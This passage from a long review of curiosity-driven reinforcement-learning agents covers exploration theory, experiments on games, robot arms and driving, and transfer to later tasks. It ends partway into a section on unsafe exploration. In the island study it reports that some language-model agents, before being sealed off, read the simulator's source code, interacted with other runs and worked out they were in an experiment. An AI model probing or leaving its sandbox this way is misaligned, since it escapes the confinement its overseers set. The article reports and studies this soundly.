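where α is the agent's initial belief, βₜ is its belief after t steps, and the limit is taken as t grows. Ψ is any continuous and strictly convex function, which means that a mixture of two different beliefs always scores less than the average of their scores. Negative entropy gives information gain, and the sum of squared probabilities gives the Brier reward.

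Suppose the agent can take finitely many actions and make finitely many observations, and it gives every world a positive initial probability. Then a policy that strictly dominates another always has a higher J. If some policy explores completely, the policies with the highest J are exactly those that explore completely. The theorem holds even if no policy can identify the real world with certainty.

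The proof first shows that if two comparable policies have almost the same J, a decoder can reconstruct the better history from the worse one with a small average error. If every world has an initial probability of at least a, an average error of ε limits the error in any one world to at most ε/a. With a = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, that limit is 0.1. The alarm example has no such positive a, because the probability of a delay approaches zero as the delay gets longer.

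If the alarm could ring only at the first 100 opportunities, the theorem would apply. Without a discount, policies would still tie, but the tie would do no harm, because an agent that plays could wait through all 100 opportunities and then answer the question.

The theorem also extends to some infinite classes of worlds, provided that they include their own limits. The alarm example does not meet this condition because, as the delay grows, its worlds approach one in which the ring that should follow inspection never comes, and the class does not include that world.

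### What the theory leaves open

These results concern the best possible policies for each reward, and Viteri and colleagues do not study whether a learning algorithm would find these policies. The results also require a specified class of possible worlds that connects what the agent observes with what it would have observed had it acted differently, and nobody has specified such a class for a robot in an office.

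Complete exploration may also be impossible. If the agent can look at only one of two unknown bits, it cannot learn both under any policy, and no policy dominates any other.

For any class of worlds, Viteri and colleagues construct a score that rewards every strict improvement in exploration. The score is a weighted sum of the errors in imitating a list of target histories, so someone has to choose the weights. No algorithm can compute such a score for every computable policy in every environment. They tested a simplified version on 22 small classes of worlds, with an agent that planned three steps. In 18 of the classes, it had a lower error than the Brier reward at imitating the hardest four-step history. But they designed the presentation and controls after inspecting these cases, and their approach never beat the Brier reward in an earlier benchmark. They do not claim that it works better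 in general.

### Is the objective or the estimate at fault?

We can separate the causes by imagining an agent that knows the correct probability of every possible world, given its data. If it still fails, the objective is the cause. It would keep watching the coin if its reward were prediction error, and keep throwing the die if its reward were information about the current state. It would also skip inspection if it were rewarded for counts, surprise or empowerment. The tie between inspection and play also comes from the objective, but through the way it adds up rewards over time, and any discount factor below 1 removes the tie.

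A poor estimate causes the failure when ensemble members agree on something none of them has learned, as in Young's example of the hidden coin. It also causes the failure of one-step learning progress in the grid world, where a better estimate of the final error improved the result from worse than random movement to one of the best.

The screen with 200 random pixels is a mixed case. Even an agent with perfect estimates would watch it for a while if it did not already know that every pixel is fair, because that is real information. Better estimates can shorten the time an agent spends on noise, but they do not make it prefer useful information. They also would not help with the four bits, where the sixteen models already represent every possible world exactly and their disagreement can still be higher for the wrong button.

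## What purely curious agents are observed to do

Agents without a task reward have learned to play video games, to walk, and to pick up and throw objects. They usually drop a skill once they can predict its results. How competent they look depends heavily on the environment. Several of the best-known experiments rewarded prediction error rather than model uncertainty, so their agents were not purely curious. But agents that seek model uncertainty have behaved similarly in environments with little randomness.

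### Games without a score

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, ran the first large study of agents with no task reward, in 54 simulated environments. Forty-eight were Atari games, and the rest were Super Mario Bros., a version of Pong in which both players learn, two mazes, a juggling task and a simulated ant with eight joints. The agent saw only the screen, and its reward was its squared error in predicting compressed features of the next image. The experimenters recorded the game score but never gave it to the agent.

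The researchers also hid the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal the task. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, an agent that receives 1 point for every step it stays alive will get a high score, since staying alive requires hitting the ball. Most algorithms stop adding up rewards when an episode ends, so any agent with positive rewards learns to put off the end. Without the signal, dying only returns the agent to the start of the game.

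The agents learned to avoid dying even without a task reward. Dying returned them to the start of the game, which they had seen more often than anything else and could predict well, so it earned them little. In Breakout, each missing brick makes the pattern less familiar, and losing the last life restores the complete wall. The agent therefore earns more by keeping the ball in play, which is also how a player scores points.

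Agents scored higher than a random player in 70% of the Atari games when their features came from a network with fixed random weights, and in 75% when the network had learned to pick out what the agent's actions affect. A random player is easy to beat, but in some games the scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the score. In Super Mario Bros., an agent that practised in 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. In two-player Pong, the curious agents kept up such long rallies that the game emulator reached a limit and began cycling through background colours, and their policy then broke down.

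In a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent did worse than a random one. Burda and colleagues attribute such failures either to poor exploration or to a score that has little to do with exploring. They suggest that curiosity works in other games because designers show players new things as they progress. A high score therefore partly reflects the game's design, and an office where a robot collects cans isn't designed to show it new rooms as it collects more.

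Pathak and colleagues later tried ensemble disagreement on Atari games with almost no randomness, again without giving the agent the score. In most games, ensemble disagreement did as well as prediction error or slightly better.

### Finding and handling objects

Almost any action in a video game changes the screen, but a robot arm above a table mostly moves through empty air, so it has to find the few actions that have interesting results. Pathak and colleagues tested whether a real seven-jointed arm could do this. They put only three objects on the table at a time, so that random movements would seldom touch one. For each action, the robot chose one of 224 × 224 points on the table, one of 16 angles, and whether to grasp or push, about 1.6 million possibilities in all. It practised with a set of 20 objects, which a person replaced when none were left in front of it, and learned to interact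 with them in fewer than 1,000 attempts.

The experimenters then took the policies saved after 700 interactions and tested them on ten objects the robot had never seen. Over 80 steps, the agent that sought disagreement touched an object about 67% of the time, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for an agent that sought prediction error.

The first two figures are good evidence that disagreement led the robot to objects. The 1% is harder to interpret because the two curious agents also learned in different ways. One adjusted its policy directly through its dynamics models, while the other used REINFORCE, a trial-and-error method that needs much more data. In a simulated version of the task, Pathak and colleagues used disagreement as the reward for both methods, and the direct method learned about ten times faster. Much of the gap between 67% and 1% may therefore be due to the training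 method.

Sancaktar and colleagues followed a simulated arm for longer as it played with several cubes. Their agent planned its actions at every step to find the most disagreement in an ensemble of graph neural networks. Each round of play lasted 2,000 steps:

| Round | Time spent playing | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 11 minutes | repeatedly moves one cube |
| 30 | 40 minutes | picks cubes up |
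| 50 | about 67 minutes | often throws and flips cubes, and moves several at once |

Three other agents, which learned an exploration policy instead of planning, rarely touched the cubes even after 300 rounds. One of them was also rewarded for disagreement, so the same curiosity can produce very different behaviour depending on whether the agent can find actions with uncertain outcomes. The type of model mattered less, since the planning agent eventually played similarly with ordinary networks.

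### Skills that appear and disappear

A curious agent has no lasting reason to use a skill, because its uncertainty fades with practice. Suppose a robot arm's reward is the amount its models disagree about what will happen, which is 4 for pushing a cube and 6 for lifting one. The arm's grasp works only one time in ten, and it learns nothing from failed grasps, so trying to lift the cube earns an average reward of 0.6. The arm therefore pushes the cube until it can predict the results well enough that the reward for pushing falls to 0.5, and then it starts trying to lift. With practice its grasp works nine times in ten, which raises the average reward for lifting to 5.4. But the arm is also collecting data about lifting, so that reward falls too, and the arm moves on to something else.

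In *Is Curiosity All You Need?* (2021), Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues tracked the behavior of a simulated arm with two cubes over 100,000 episodes. The reward was the prediction error of a single dynamics model. At first the arm pushed both cubes around. It then learned to push them up the sloping walls of their bin, which made them easier to pick up. After about 15,000 episodes it began to favor the red cube and to lift it for sustained periods, and by 25,000 it could pick cubes up without using the walls. At around 40,000 it was carrying cubes out of the work area and moving them long distances close to the ground. By 70,000 it was balancing them on their edges and corners, and after 80,000 it began to move both at once.

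In the same experiment, a simulated humanoid robot with 20 joints learned to stay upright in the first 2,000 episodes and then to stumble forwards and backwards. After nearly 40,000 episodes it could balance on one foot with the other leg stretched out, using its arms as a counterweight. It then learned to catch itself when it fell backwards, which led it to sit down and try out movements on the ground. At around 55,000 episodes it went back to walking, now with quick turns and backward leaps, and after 70,000 it returned to balancing on one foot and added knee bends.

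Part of this progress came from a rule of the simulation, which ended an episode as soon as the robot's hips tilted more than 15° from upright. Since the reward was never negative, longer episodes meant more reward, so the robot was rewarded for keeping its balance whether or not balancing was interesting. Burda and colleagues had removed this kind of signal from their games. Each of the two timelines also describes a single run, so the order of the skills may be partly due to chance, although Groth and colleagues report that varied behaviour emerged consistently.

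The skills disappear because one policy network keeps adapting to a reward that changes with every update of the dynamics model, so new behaviour overwrites the old. Groth and colleagues therefore saved a copy of the policy every 100 episodes. To teach an arm to lift the red cube, they gave it five randomly chosen copies as fixed helper skills. Copies saved between episodes 10,000 and 30,000 sped up learning about as much as hand-designed intermediate rewards did. The last policy would have been a poor choice of helper, since the arm lifted the cube most reliably between about episodes 20,000 and 35,000.

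Sancaktar and colleagues consider saving copies a stopgap. Their own agent has no policy network to overwrite. It plans its actions afresh from its dynamics models, so it can lift a cube again whenever lifting becomes useful, provided the models still predict lifting correctly. Planning this way limits the agent to discovering behaviour that fits within its planning horizon.

### Novelty, information and control

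Curiosity is one of several rewards that need no task. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) compared three of them: novelty (visits to rarely seen states), information gain, and empowerment (control over what happens next). The agent moved through a small grid world where lava cells killed it and ice cells made it slip in random directions. It started in a corner behind a narrow gap between walls and lava.

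Over 10,000 steps, the agent that sought information gain discovered the most states but died often. Its model learned how movement works on ordinary floor almost at once but needed many visits to the ice to estimate where the agent would slide, and from the ice the agent slid into the lava. The agent that sought empowerment never died because it never left its starting position. The agent rewarded for the sum of information gain and empowerment explored most of the grid, avoided the ice once it had learned that it could not control its movements there, and discovered more states per death than the agents given only one of the two rewards.

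Burda's agents avoided death because it returned them to something familiar. Dying had the same effect in the grid world, but there was enough to learn from the ice next to the lava to make the risk worthwhile. A curious agent's apparent caution can therefore disappear when interesting things are closer to dangerous ones.

Mantiuk and colleagues also tested agents that learned a world model from images. When walls moved at random, the agent rewarded for information gain kept watching them instead of exploring. They conclude that information gain often fails to separate the two kinds of uncertainty in practice. The way they measured it probably contributed to this result. The reward was the change in the agent's estimate of the current hidden state, which stays high for random movement just as it does for repeated throws of a die.

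*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) also compares such agents with people. In the study, 24 adults and 26 children aged eight to twelve played the game Crafter for up to 20 minutes. They learned what the buttons did but got no goal and saw no score. Artificial agents played the same game for a million steps, with 13 training runs for each of three rewards. The first reward was for varied states, the second was for novelty at the edge of familiar territory (a stand-in for information gain), and the third was a task reward for staying alive and unlocking achievements, such as making a pickaxe.

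Adults outscored the agents without a task reward on every measure of exploration, and those agents needed over 100 times as many interactions to perform similarly. Agents with the task reward did better than the other two types of agent on most measures, so the learning algorithm was not the only thing limiting those without one. People also had an advantage because about half of the adults and three-quarters of the children had played Minecraft, which Crafter resembles.

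In the 2025 version of the study, the variety of states and empowerment rose consistently with a player's progress, but information gain did not. Lidayan and colleagues estimated information gain from how often a player tried each action in each situation, and a player can raise that number by trying many actions that do nothing. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) published a revised version in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November. According to Frontier's summary of the paper (2026), all three measures rise with progress in both adults and children, though information gain has the weakest link in children.

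For both people and agents, the variety of states visited rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept growing. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that novelty is the better guide early on, and control later. But these are correlations, and a player who makes progress for any reason will see more states and gain more control. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* tested motives more directly by fitting learning models to people's choices, and a novelty-seeking model described those choices most accurately. Those participants could also earn money by reaching certain goals, so they were not exploring purely out of curiosity.

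### Language models on an island

All the agents so far, apart from the random ones, had a number to maximise. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) studied agents without one in *Is this machine playing?*. They connected Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, to a body on a simulated island and left 13 copies there for 30 hours each. The agents had no task, no reward for uncertainty and no further training. Their behaviour came from a model already trained on huge amounts of human writing and from a short set of instructions. One file described the agent as naturally curious and easily bored, and whenever an agent stopped, an automatic message told it to continue doing whatever it wanted.

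The island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. An agent received the position of every object as text and could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw things. Every hour, the island reset and the agent lost its conversation history. It kept only the files where it recorded events and what it had learned.

The agents started in identical conditions but spent their time differently. Eight climbed the highest peak, the Spire, and four built towers of at least ten blocks. Some used the ring as a basketball hoop or rolled the rock at cubes set up as bowling pins. One accidentally threw the ring into the sea, then built a heart out of cubes in its memory. Another laid out a new figure on the ground every hour for 25 hours; the figures included a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat. Some also rested, answering each automatic message with a single full stop.

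The ground figures show that this behaviour is far from curiosity in the sense of a reward for uncertainty. After a few hours, the agent could predict well what happens when it places a cube on flat ground. A purely curious agent would have gained almost no reward from building the twentieth figure and would have looked for something it could not predict, such as the platforms that this agent never climbed.

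Other episodes looked much more like a search for information. One agent tested whether a block thrown during a jump picks up the jump's speed. It threw blocks from the ground and in mid-air with the same settings, and the mid-air throws went much higher. It then predicted that a block thrown on the way down would not rise as far, and confirmed this. Six agents discovered the mid-air throw, which the researchers had not known was possible. A coding model had added the effect when it wrote the simulator.

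Cloos and colleagues then gave each of the 13 agents four tasks of one hour each, and compared them with 13 agents that had no memories of the island:

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | New to the island |
|---|---|---|
| Built more than two towers of five blocks | 8 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Objects placed on the Spire, on average | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Threw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 10 of 13 | fewer than half |
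| Tallest single tower | about the same | about the same |

The improvement came from the agents' notes, since the underlying model never changed. Twelve cubes are enough for only two towers of five, but almost all the agents had discovered that throwing the rock hard enough produces more cubes. When the researchers deleted every mention of this technique from one agent's files, the number of towers it built fell from six to two, while its scores on the other tasks stayed the same. After they deleted the mid-air throw from another agent's files, it took 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire instead of one.

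Notes could also do harm. The agent that drew the figures had recorded, as a verified fact, that jumping was useless for climbing, and advised its future self not to waste time on it. It never got onto a raised platform in its 30 hours or in the later tasks. Another agent believed that it had to throw blocks to stack them, and it built taller towers after the researchers deleted that belief.

The comparison shows that time on the island helped, but it doesn't show that free play is better than practice, because there was no third group that spent its 30 hours on assigned tasks.

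Describing the agent as curious seems to explain little of its behaviour. Five more agents ran without that description and with shorter instructions, and their range of activities was not clearly different. The choice of model mattered more. Five agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five using Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 did far fewer kinds of things, and the GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or working on their files. These agents also ran in different software, which may account for part of the difference. But Anthropic's smaller models also played less than Opus 4.7, and they ran in the same software. Over ten hours, Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as the smallest, Haiku 4.5, on each of four signs of play, such as inventing rules and make-believe. Another language model scored the agents without being told which model was which.

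In early runs, before the researchers sealed the agents off, some of them looked for information outside the island. They read the simulator's source code, found other runs and began interacting with them. Some worked out from the names of nearby folders that they were part of an experiment, and started taking notes on its possible purpose.

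## How useful the collected experience is for later tasks

In simulated control tasks, a purely curious agent's experience often helps with tasks chosen later, and models learned without a task reward have worked as well for new tasks as models learned with one. The benefit is smaller when the environment contains more than the agent has time to learn. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which the new task changes only the reward, not the environment.

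### Measures and fair comparisons

The zero-shot tests by Keller and colleagues and Iten and colleagues measure the quality of the agent's model, because the agent uses the model to work out a policy for the new task. Other researchers use "zero-shot" to mean running the exploration policy itself, with no information about the new task, and counting how often it succeeds. This measures how the agent behaves when exploring, so an agent with an excellent model can still fail.

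Few-shot adaptation depends on how much practice the agent gets and on which of its policy, world model and stored data it keeps from exploration. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) reports exploration, few-shot adaptation and longer fine-tuning separately because methods aim for different kinds of knowledge. Tests of *transfer* compare the curious agent with one that gathered its experience for some other task.

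A fair comparison between an agent that explores first and one that trains only on the task gives both the same learning algorithm and the same total number of interactions, including exploration. In *Remember to be Curious* (2026), one agent explored scans of buildings for 110 million steps and then practised a task for 8 million, while the other practised the task for all 118 million. If the comparison had counted only the curious agent's 8 million task steps, that agent would have looked almost 15 times as efficient even if both had ended with the same score.

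Counting all the exploration against a single task can also understate its usefulness. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) treats exploration as upfront work that designers can spread over all later tasks in the same environment.

### Early benchmarks

In URLB, a 2021 benchmark by Laskin and colleagues, the best algorithms reached 40–70% of the score of an agent trained fully on the task. When the agents received exact positions instead of images, starting from random weights worked about as well as most of the algorithms. In 9 of 18 comparisons, longer exploration left later performance unchanged or made it worse.

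Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, carried over only the agent's data and not its policy:

1. An agent explores for a million steps without a task reward and stores every transition.
2. The experimenters name a task and work out the reward for each stored transition.
3. A new policy learns from these records alone, with no further interaction.

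One experiment compared two sets of records from a simulated two-legged walker, one from an agent that sought out rarely visited states and the other from an agent that was learning to stand. Across four tasks, policies trained on the exploratory records scored 106% higher on average than policies trained on the standing agent's records, which were of little use except for standing. A single exploratory dataset was enough to nearly solve both standing and walking, though running remained further from the best possible score.

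### Training on one task and testing on its opposite

Iten and colleagues tested all three regimes of their objective (greedy, balanced and purely curious). They paired each trained task with a new one that required contrasting behaviour. The balanced agent used the λ values below, where "falling" means that λ declined during training.

| Simulated system | Trained task | New task | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
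| Car in a valley | climb the right slope | climb the left slope | 50, falling |
| Running robot | run forwards | run backwards | 2, falling |
| Hopping robot | hop forwards | hop backwards | 10 |
| Pendulum | stay upright | swing down | 10, falling |
| Pendulum | stay down | swing up | 50, falling |
| Reaching arm | reach a target | keep away from it | 0.17 |
| Pushing arm | push an object to a target | push it away | 0.56 |

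The purely curious agent did best on the new task in all seven cases. The balanced agent generally did best on the trained task, especially where rewards were sparse.

The second pendulum task shows why. An agent rewarded for keeping the pendulum down has no reason to move it, so its model gets hardly any data about the upper half of the swing. The purely curious agent stops earning reward for leaving the pendulum down once it can predict what happens there. If the task later changes to swinging the pendulum up, only the curious agent has data on that motion.

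Opposite tasks are also about the hardest test for an agent with a task reward. If the new task had been to run forwards a little faster, the data from running forwards would have been useful, and the purely curious agent's lead would probably have been smaller or absent. The seven results are therefore good evidence that exploring without a task reward helps when the designers' guess about the later task is badly wrong, but weaker evidence that it helps when the later task resembles the one they already have.

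Iten and colleagues also varied λ, the weight on curiosity, for the running robot, the hopping robot and the two arms. Raising it from zero improved performance on the new task while performance on the trained task stayed strong, but very large values could hurt performance on the trained task.

### Twenty-four intrinsic rewards compared

Keller and colleagues compared 24 intrinsic rewards in one agent, which used the same Dreamer world model and training procedure as Plan2Explore. Nine of the rewards were based on curiosity, four on entropy and eleven on competency. Each reward could affect the world model only through the experience it led the agent to collect.

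The first test covered 25 simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a robot walk, with joint positions and similar measurements as input. After a million steps of exploration, many of the rewards produced models whose zero-shot policies scored as well as an agent trained on the task. The comparison averages only the middle half of the results, so it can hide failures on the hardest tasks.

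The second test used Craftax, where the agent sees images and earns reward for achievements such as making a stone pickaxe. Many achievements require earlier ones, so the agent must find resources and combine them in the right order. After five million steps, the best zero-shot policy reached 51% of the score of an agent trained on the task. Many entropy and competency rewards that had beaten random exploration in the control tasks did no better than random in Craftax.

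Keller and colleagues attribute the gap to Craftax itself, which requires long plans and a memory of what the agent saw earlier. A walker's movements, in contrast, follow regular physics that a model can exploit everywhere. Images alone don't explain the gap, because zero-shot transfer from images worked well for the two-legged walker.

Results in Craftax were better after some practice. The strongest agent used Never Give Up (NGU), a reward that multiplies novelty within the current episode by novelty over the agent's whole life. It scored 15.8 after 500,000 steps of practice, while an agent that started from scratch, without prior exploration, scored 5.9 after the same practice. The agent that started from scratch needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8, about six times as many.

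That factor of six leaves out the five million steps of exploration. For a single task, exploring first took 5.5 million steps and starting from scratch took 3.1 million. If a second task in Craftax benefited equally, the totals would be 6 million and 6.2 million, so the investment would just pay off. (The two learning curves also come from slightly different evaluation procedures, which makes the factor approximate.)

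Curiosity was the strongest family of rewards overall, but it includes more than pure curiosity. Only three of its nine rewards, Disagreement, MAX and CIG, use an ensemble to estimate model uncertainty. The next table shows the average gain from exploration after few-shot practice for ten of the 24 rewards, as a percentage of a fully trained agent's score. Each average covers nine settings: the walker with joint measurements, the walker with images, and Craftax, each with three types of world model.

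| Reward | Family | What earns reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proto-RL | entropy | rarely visited states, compared through learned features | 25.8 |
| NGU | curiosity | short-term and lifelong novelty | 23.8 |
| RND | curiosity | failure to imitate a random network | 20.1 |
| Disagreement | curiosity | model uncertainty | 19.8 |
| MAX | curiosity | model uncertainty | 18.0 |
| Vanilla Curiosity | curiosity | prediction error | 17.7 |
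| ICM | curiosity | prediction error in learned features | 12.8 |
| CIG | curiosity | model uncertainty, corrected for overlap | 10.7 |
| C-TeC | curiosity | distance between present and future states | 0.8 |
| APT variant | entropy | rarely visited states | −1.7 |

Disagreement did well, but not much better than simpler rewards. Plain prediction error was almost as good and did especially well in Craftax's zero-shot test, perhaps because these environments contain little of the endless noise that traps agents rewarded for it. CIG, which came first in Joseph and colleagues' comparison, gained only about half as much as Disagreement. Small gaps in the table mean little because the rewards differ in their features and settings as well as in what they measure.

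### How the world model's representation matters

Keller and colleagues tried three ways for a world model to compress its observations. DreamerV3 learns a compressed state from which it can reconstruct the observation. NE-Dreamer learns to predict the compressed version of the next observation. R2-Dreamer matches its internal state to a compressed version of the current observation and discourages features that repeat one another. NE-Dreamer and R2-Dreamer don't have to reconstruct the image, so they can more easily leave out details.

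No intrinsic reward was best with every representation. In Craftax, DreamerV3 gave the best zero-shot results for curiosity and entropy rewards, while competency rewards did better with the other two representations. In another test, agents explored with the two-legged walker and then had to stand, walk and run. R2-Dreamer could transfer well when the agents received joint measurements, and DreamerV3 suited curiosity and entropy rewards when they received images.

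This is unsurprising, because the agent can't be curious about a detail that the world model leaves out, and the later task policy can't use it. The three world models also differ in other parts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reconstruction.

### When more practice inside the model does harm

Practising inside a world model costs no real interactions, so one might expect more of it to be better. Keller and colleagues tested this with the seven best intrinsic rewards. They gave the task policy 5,000, 50,000 or 500,000 updates inside the model before it practised in the environment. (The policies with 500,000 updates had trained throughout exploration, while the others started fresh afterwards.)

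For the walker with images, more updates improved both the first attempt and later adaptation. In Craftax, going from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved the first attempt but made adaptation worse. At 500,000 updates, the first attempt no longer improved and adaptation was much worse.

Keller and colleagues suggest that the model was accurate about familiar situations but poor at representing the steps needed for further progress. Suppose an agent's model correctly predicts what happens when the agent gathers wood but wrongly implies that a workbench is useless. The policy learns to gather wood after a short period of practice inside the model, and with longer practice it does so more and more exclusively, because nothing in the model rewards an alternative. It then seldom tries the workbench in the real game, so the model gets little of the data that would correct it. A designer who expects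 the agent to keep learning may therefore do better to stop the practice inside the model early, even if the agent performs worse at first.

### Simulated driving

*InDRiVE* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) tested disagreement in CARLA, a driving simulator. The agent saw a camera image in which colours marked roads, cars and other categories. It explored one town for 500,000 steps, with the disagreement among eight predictors as its only reward. It then practised one of two tasks for 10,000 steps, with its world model fixed. The paper compared this agent with a Dreamer agent trained on the task for all 510,000 steps, and with agents that explored using RND's reward or ICM's prediction error.

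The table gives the percentage of drives that ended at the destination without a collision, a lane violation or driving off the road, averaged over four routes:

| Test | Agent | Familiar town | New town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Disagreement | 75.7 | 73.2 |
| Zero-shot | RND | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| Zero-shot | ICM | 62.6 | 48.6 |
| Lane following | Disagreement | 97.6 | 93.7 |
| Lane following | RND | 95.7 | 95.0 |
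| Lane following | Task-trained | 100 | 89.0 |
| Collision avoidance | Disagreement | 96.4 | 94.8 |
| Collision avoidance | RND | 93.6 | 88.8 |
| Collision avoidance | Task-trained | 92.1 | 88.4 |

The agent that sought disagreement avoided collisions better than the task-trained agent in both towns, with about a fiftieth as much practice on the task. At lane following, it did slightly worse than the task-trained agent in the familiar town but better in the new one, where RND did slightly better than both.

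The zero-shot figures, which come from running the exploration policy itself, need more caution because they don't show that curiosity alone taught the car to drive properly. A training episode ended as soon as the car hit something, crossed a lane marking, left the road or drove the wrong way. The disagreement reward is never negative, so a car that stayed in its lane collected reward for longer. The humanoid robot that learned to balance had a similar incentive. The published formulas for RND and ICM subtract a running average from the reward, which weakens this incentive and may explain part of their lower scores. The policy also received no route, so the test measured orderly driving, not navigation.

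The March 2025 version of the study shows how much the set-up matters. Khanzada and Kwon listed 10,000 training steps for their curious agent and 510,000 for the task-trained Dreamer agent, but left out the curious agent's 500,000 steps of exploration. The curious agent scored 66% on collision avoidance in the familiar town and 83% in the new one, against 74% and 98% for the task-trained agent. It was also penalised for sharp steering, so it was not purely curious. It did clearly better at lane following, but the task-trained agent's figures there are identical to the curious agent's zero-shot figures, which looks like a copying error. The December version has a fairer training budget and is better evidence, though it tests only one new town and a car with nine possible actions and no brake.

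### Does broad coverage make experience generally useful?

Iten and colleagues conclude that ignoring the task reward gives an agent a globally accurate model, which generalises better to unseen tasks. The proofs about falling uncertainty support this reasoning, but it holds only if the later task takes place in the environment the agent explored and the agent had enough time to cover that environment.

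Most experiments satisfy the first condition by design. For example, running backwards uses the same legs and floor as running forwards. The driving study tested its agent in a different town, and *Remember to be Curious* tested its agent in new buildings. Both agents performed well, but the new places resembled the old ones. If the floor became slippery, low uncertainty would not ensure accurate predictions, because the models in the ensemble could all make the same outdated prediction.

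The second condition fails in a large world. Suppose the can-collecting robot has 1,000 visits to learn how many cans each room usually holds, and the later task involves only ten rooms. Each room's count varies by about 3 cans from day to day, so after n visits the robot's estimate is typically off by 3/√n cans. A purely curious robot spreads its visits evenly, because it is most uncertain about the room it has visited least. A robot that already knows which ten rooms matter gives each of them 100 visits.

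| Rooms in the building | Curious robot's visits per room | Its typical error | Error of the robot that knows the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | at most 1 | 9 of the 10 rooms unseen | 0.3 |

In the smallest building, the curious robot has a usable estimate for any ten rooms. In the largest, it has learned just as much in total, but almost none of it concerns the task. The size of the building doesn't affect the other robot, but if the task moves to ten different rooms, that robot has no information about them.

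In experiments by Yarats and colleagues, random movements gave a simulated robot arm better data for a reaching task than any of their eight exploration methods, including Disagreement. The exploring arms had spent much of their time outside the workspace, where the task gives little reward, while random movements kept the hand near its starting position. None of the data let their simulated running robot run as fast as the best policy, probably because exploration in this case had not gone far enough into the states where fast running happens.

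Keller and colleagues found that transfer was also uneven in a simulated kitchen. After a million steps, the agent rewarded by RND always succeeded at the microwave task. None of the 24 rewards led to a model that could open the hinged cabinet, and only Proto-RL led to any success with the bottom burner, in 20% of attempts. Intrinsic rewards don't prioritize the tasks a person would consider ordinary in a kitchen over other ways of moving an arm.

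Coverage is most relevant where finding the reward is the hard part. In *Remember to be Curious*, one task was to pick apples scattered through a building. The agent that had explored first beat the one trained only on apples, and its advantage was larger when the training buildings held fewer apples. Its competitor tended to search a single room. (The intrinsic reward was the error of a 3D reconstruction in predicting the next view. In a static building that error comes mostly from places the agent hasn't seen, so it behaves much like model uncertainty.)

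Several methods add a guess about which experience will matter later. *SENSEI* (2025) argues that general exploration may be too limited when exploring efficiently requires meaningful behaviour, so it also rewards the agent for situations that a vision-language model would rate as interesting. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* lets an agent set its own goals, and acknowledges that the features chosen to describe those goals build in a bias about which behaviours are worth mastering. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) objects that methods for learning a collection of skills reward skills for being distinct, predictable or wide-ranging, not for being useful to a still unknown objective. The same objection applies to rewarding model uncertainty. An agent that also follows a guess about relevance is no longer purely curious, and it will explore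 badly if the guess is wrong.

### What this means for choosing λ

If the designers know the task, the evidence favours a finite λ, but they have to tune it for each environment. The values Iten and colleagues used differ by a factor of almost 300.

The algorithm that Iten and colleagues used to adjust λ during training minimises the average of

log λ × [σ(x, u) − σ(x, ū)]

where u is the action of the current policy in state x, and ū is the action of a slowly updated copy of that policy. If the current action has an uncertainty of 1 and the copy's action 3, the expression is −2 log λ, so the algorithm raises λ to make it smaller. The weight on curiosity thus goes up when the policy starts to explore less than it recently did. In their experiments λ usually fell as training went on. This method helps with a known task, but it contains no information about tasks that may come later.

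When the later task is uncertain, the choice between a balanced agent and a purely curious one depends on how likely the task is to change. Suppose the balanced agent would score 90 on the present task and 50 on a new one, and the purely curious agent 70 and 80. The balanced agent then has the higher expected score only if the chance that the task stays the same is above 60%. These numbers are invented, but designers can estimate real ones by holding back a few known tasks and using them to test agents that weight curiosity and task reward differently.

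The usefulness of the collected experience also depends on the size of the environment. With a pendulum or a single robot on a flat floor, an agent can explore nearly everything within its reach, so dropping the task reward does little harm. In a large building, or in Craftax, even a rough task reward can help the agent by guiding its exploration. For example, a reward for collecting cans would keep a robot near the rooms where people work, and a later task such as delivering post is likely to involve those rooms too.

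## Damage, traps and constraints on exploration

An agent may break things while it explores, so a comparison should cover that damage as well as how well the agent does on later tasks. A reward based only on uncertainty doesn't account for harm. If the can-collecting robot's models agree about what happens in a corridor but disagree about what happens when it drives down the stairs, it gets more reward for driving down the stairs. The incentive to fall goes away only when the models can predict the fall, or when the fall leads somewhere with less to learn, as dying did in the video games.

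### Unsafe exploration in experiments

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) tested the purely curious agent OPAX on two simulated systems, a pendulum and a cart that balances a pole, with some states marked as unsafe. Over ten episodes of exploration, OPAX covered the possible states well but repeatedly crossed the safety limits. This is expected, because its objective did not include those limits.

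Crossing a line in a simulator does no damage. Clear evidence from real robots is scarcer, partly because people restrict what can go wrong. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) describes a real robot that discovered skills without supervision. The paper calls the method safe, but a person had to bring the robot back whenever it left its arena. The robot was not purely curious, because the method doesn't explicitly reward variety. A robot that sought out unfamiliar states would probably leave the arena more often.

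### Knowledge-seeking agents

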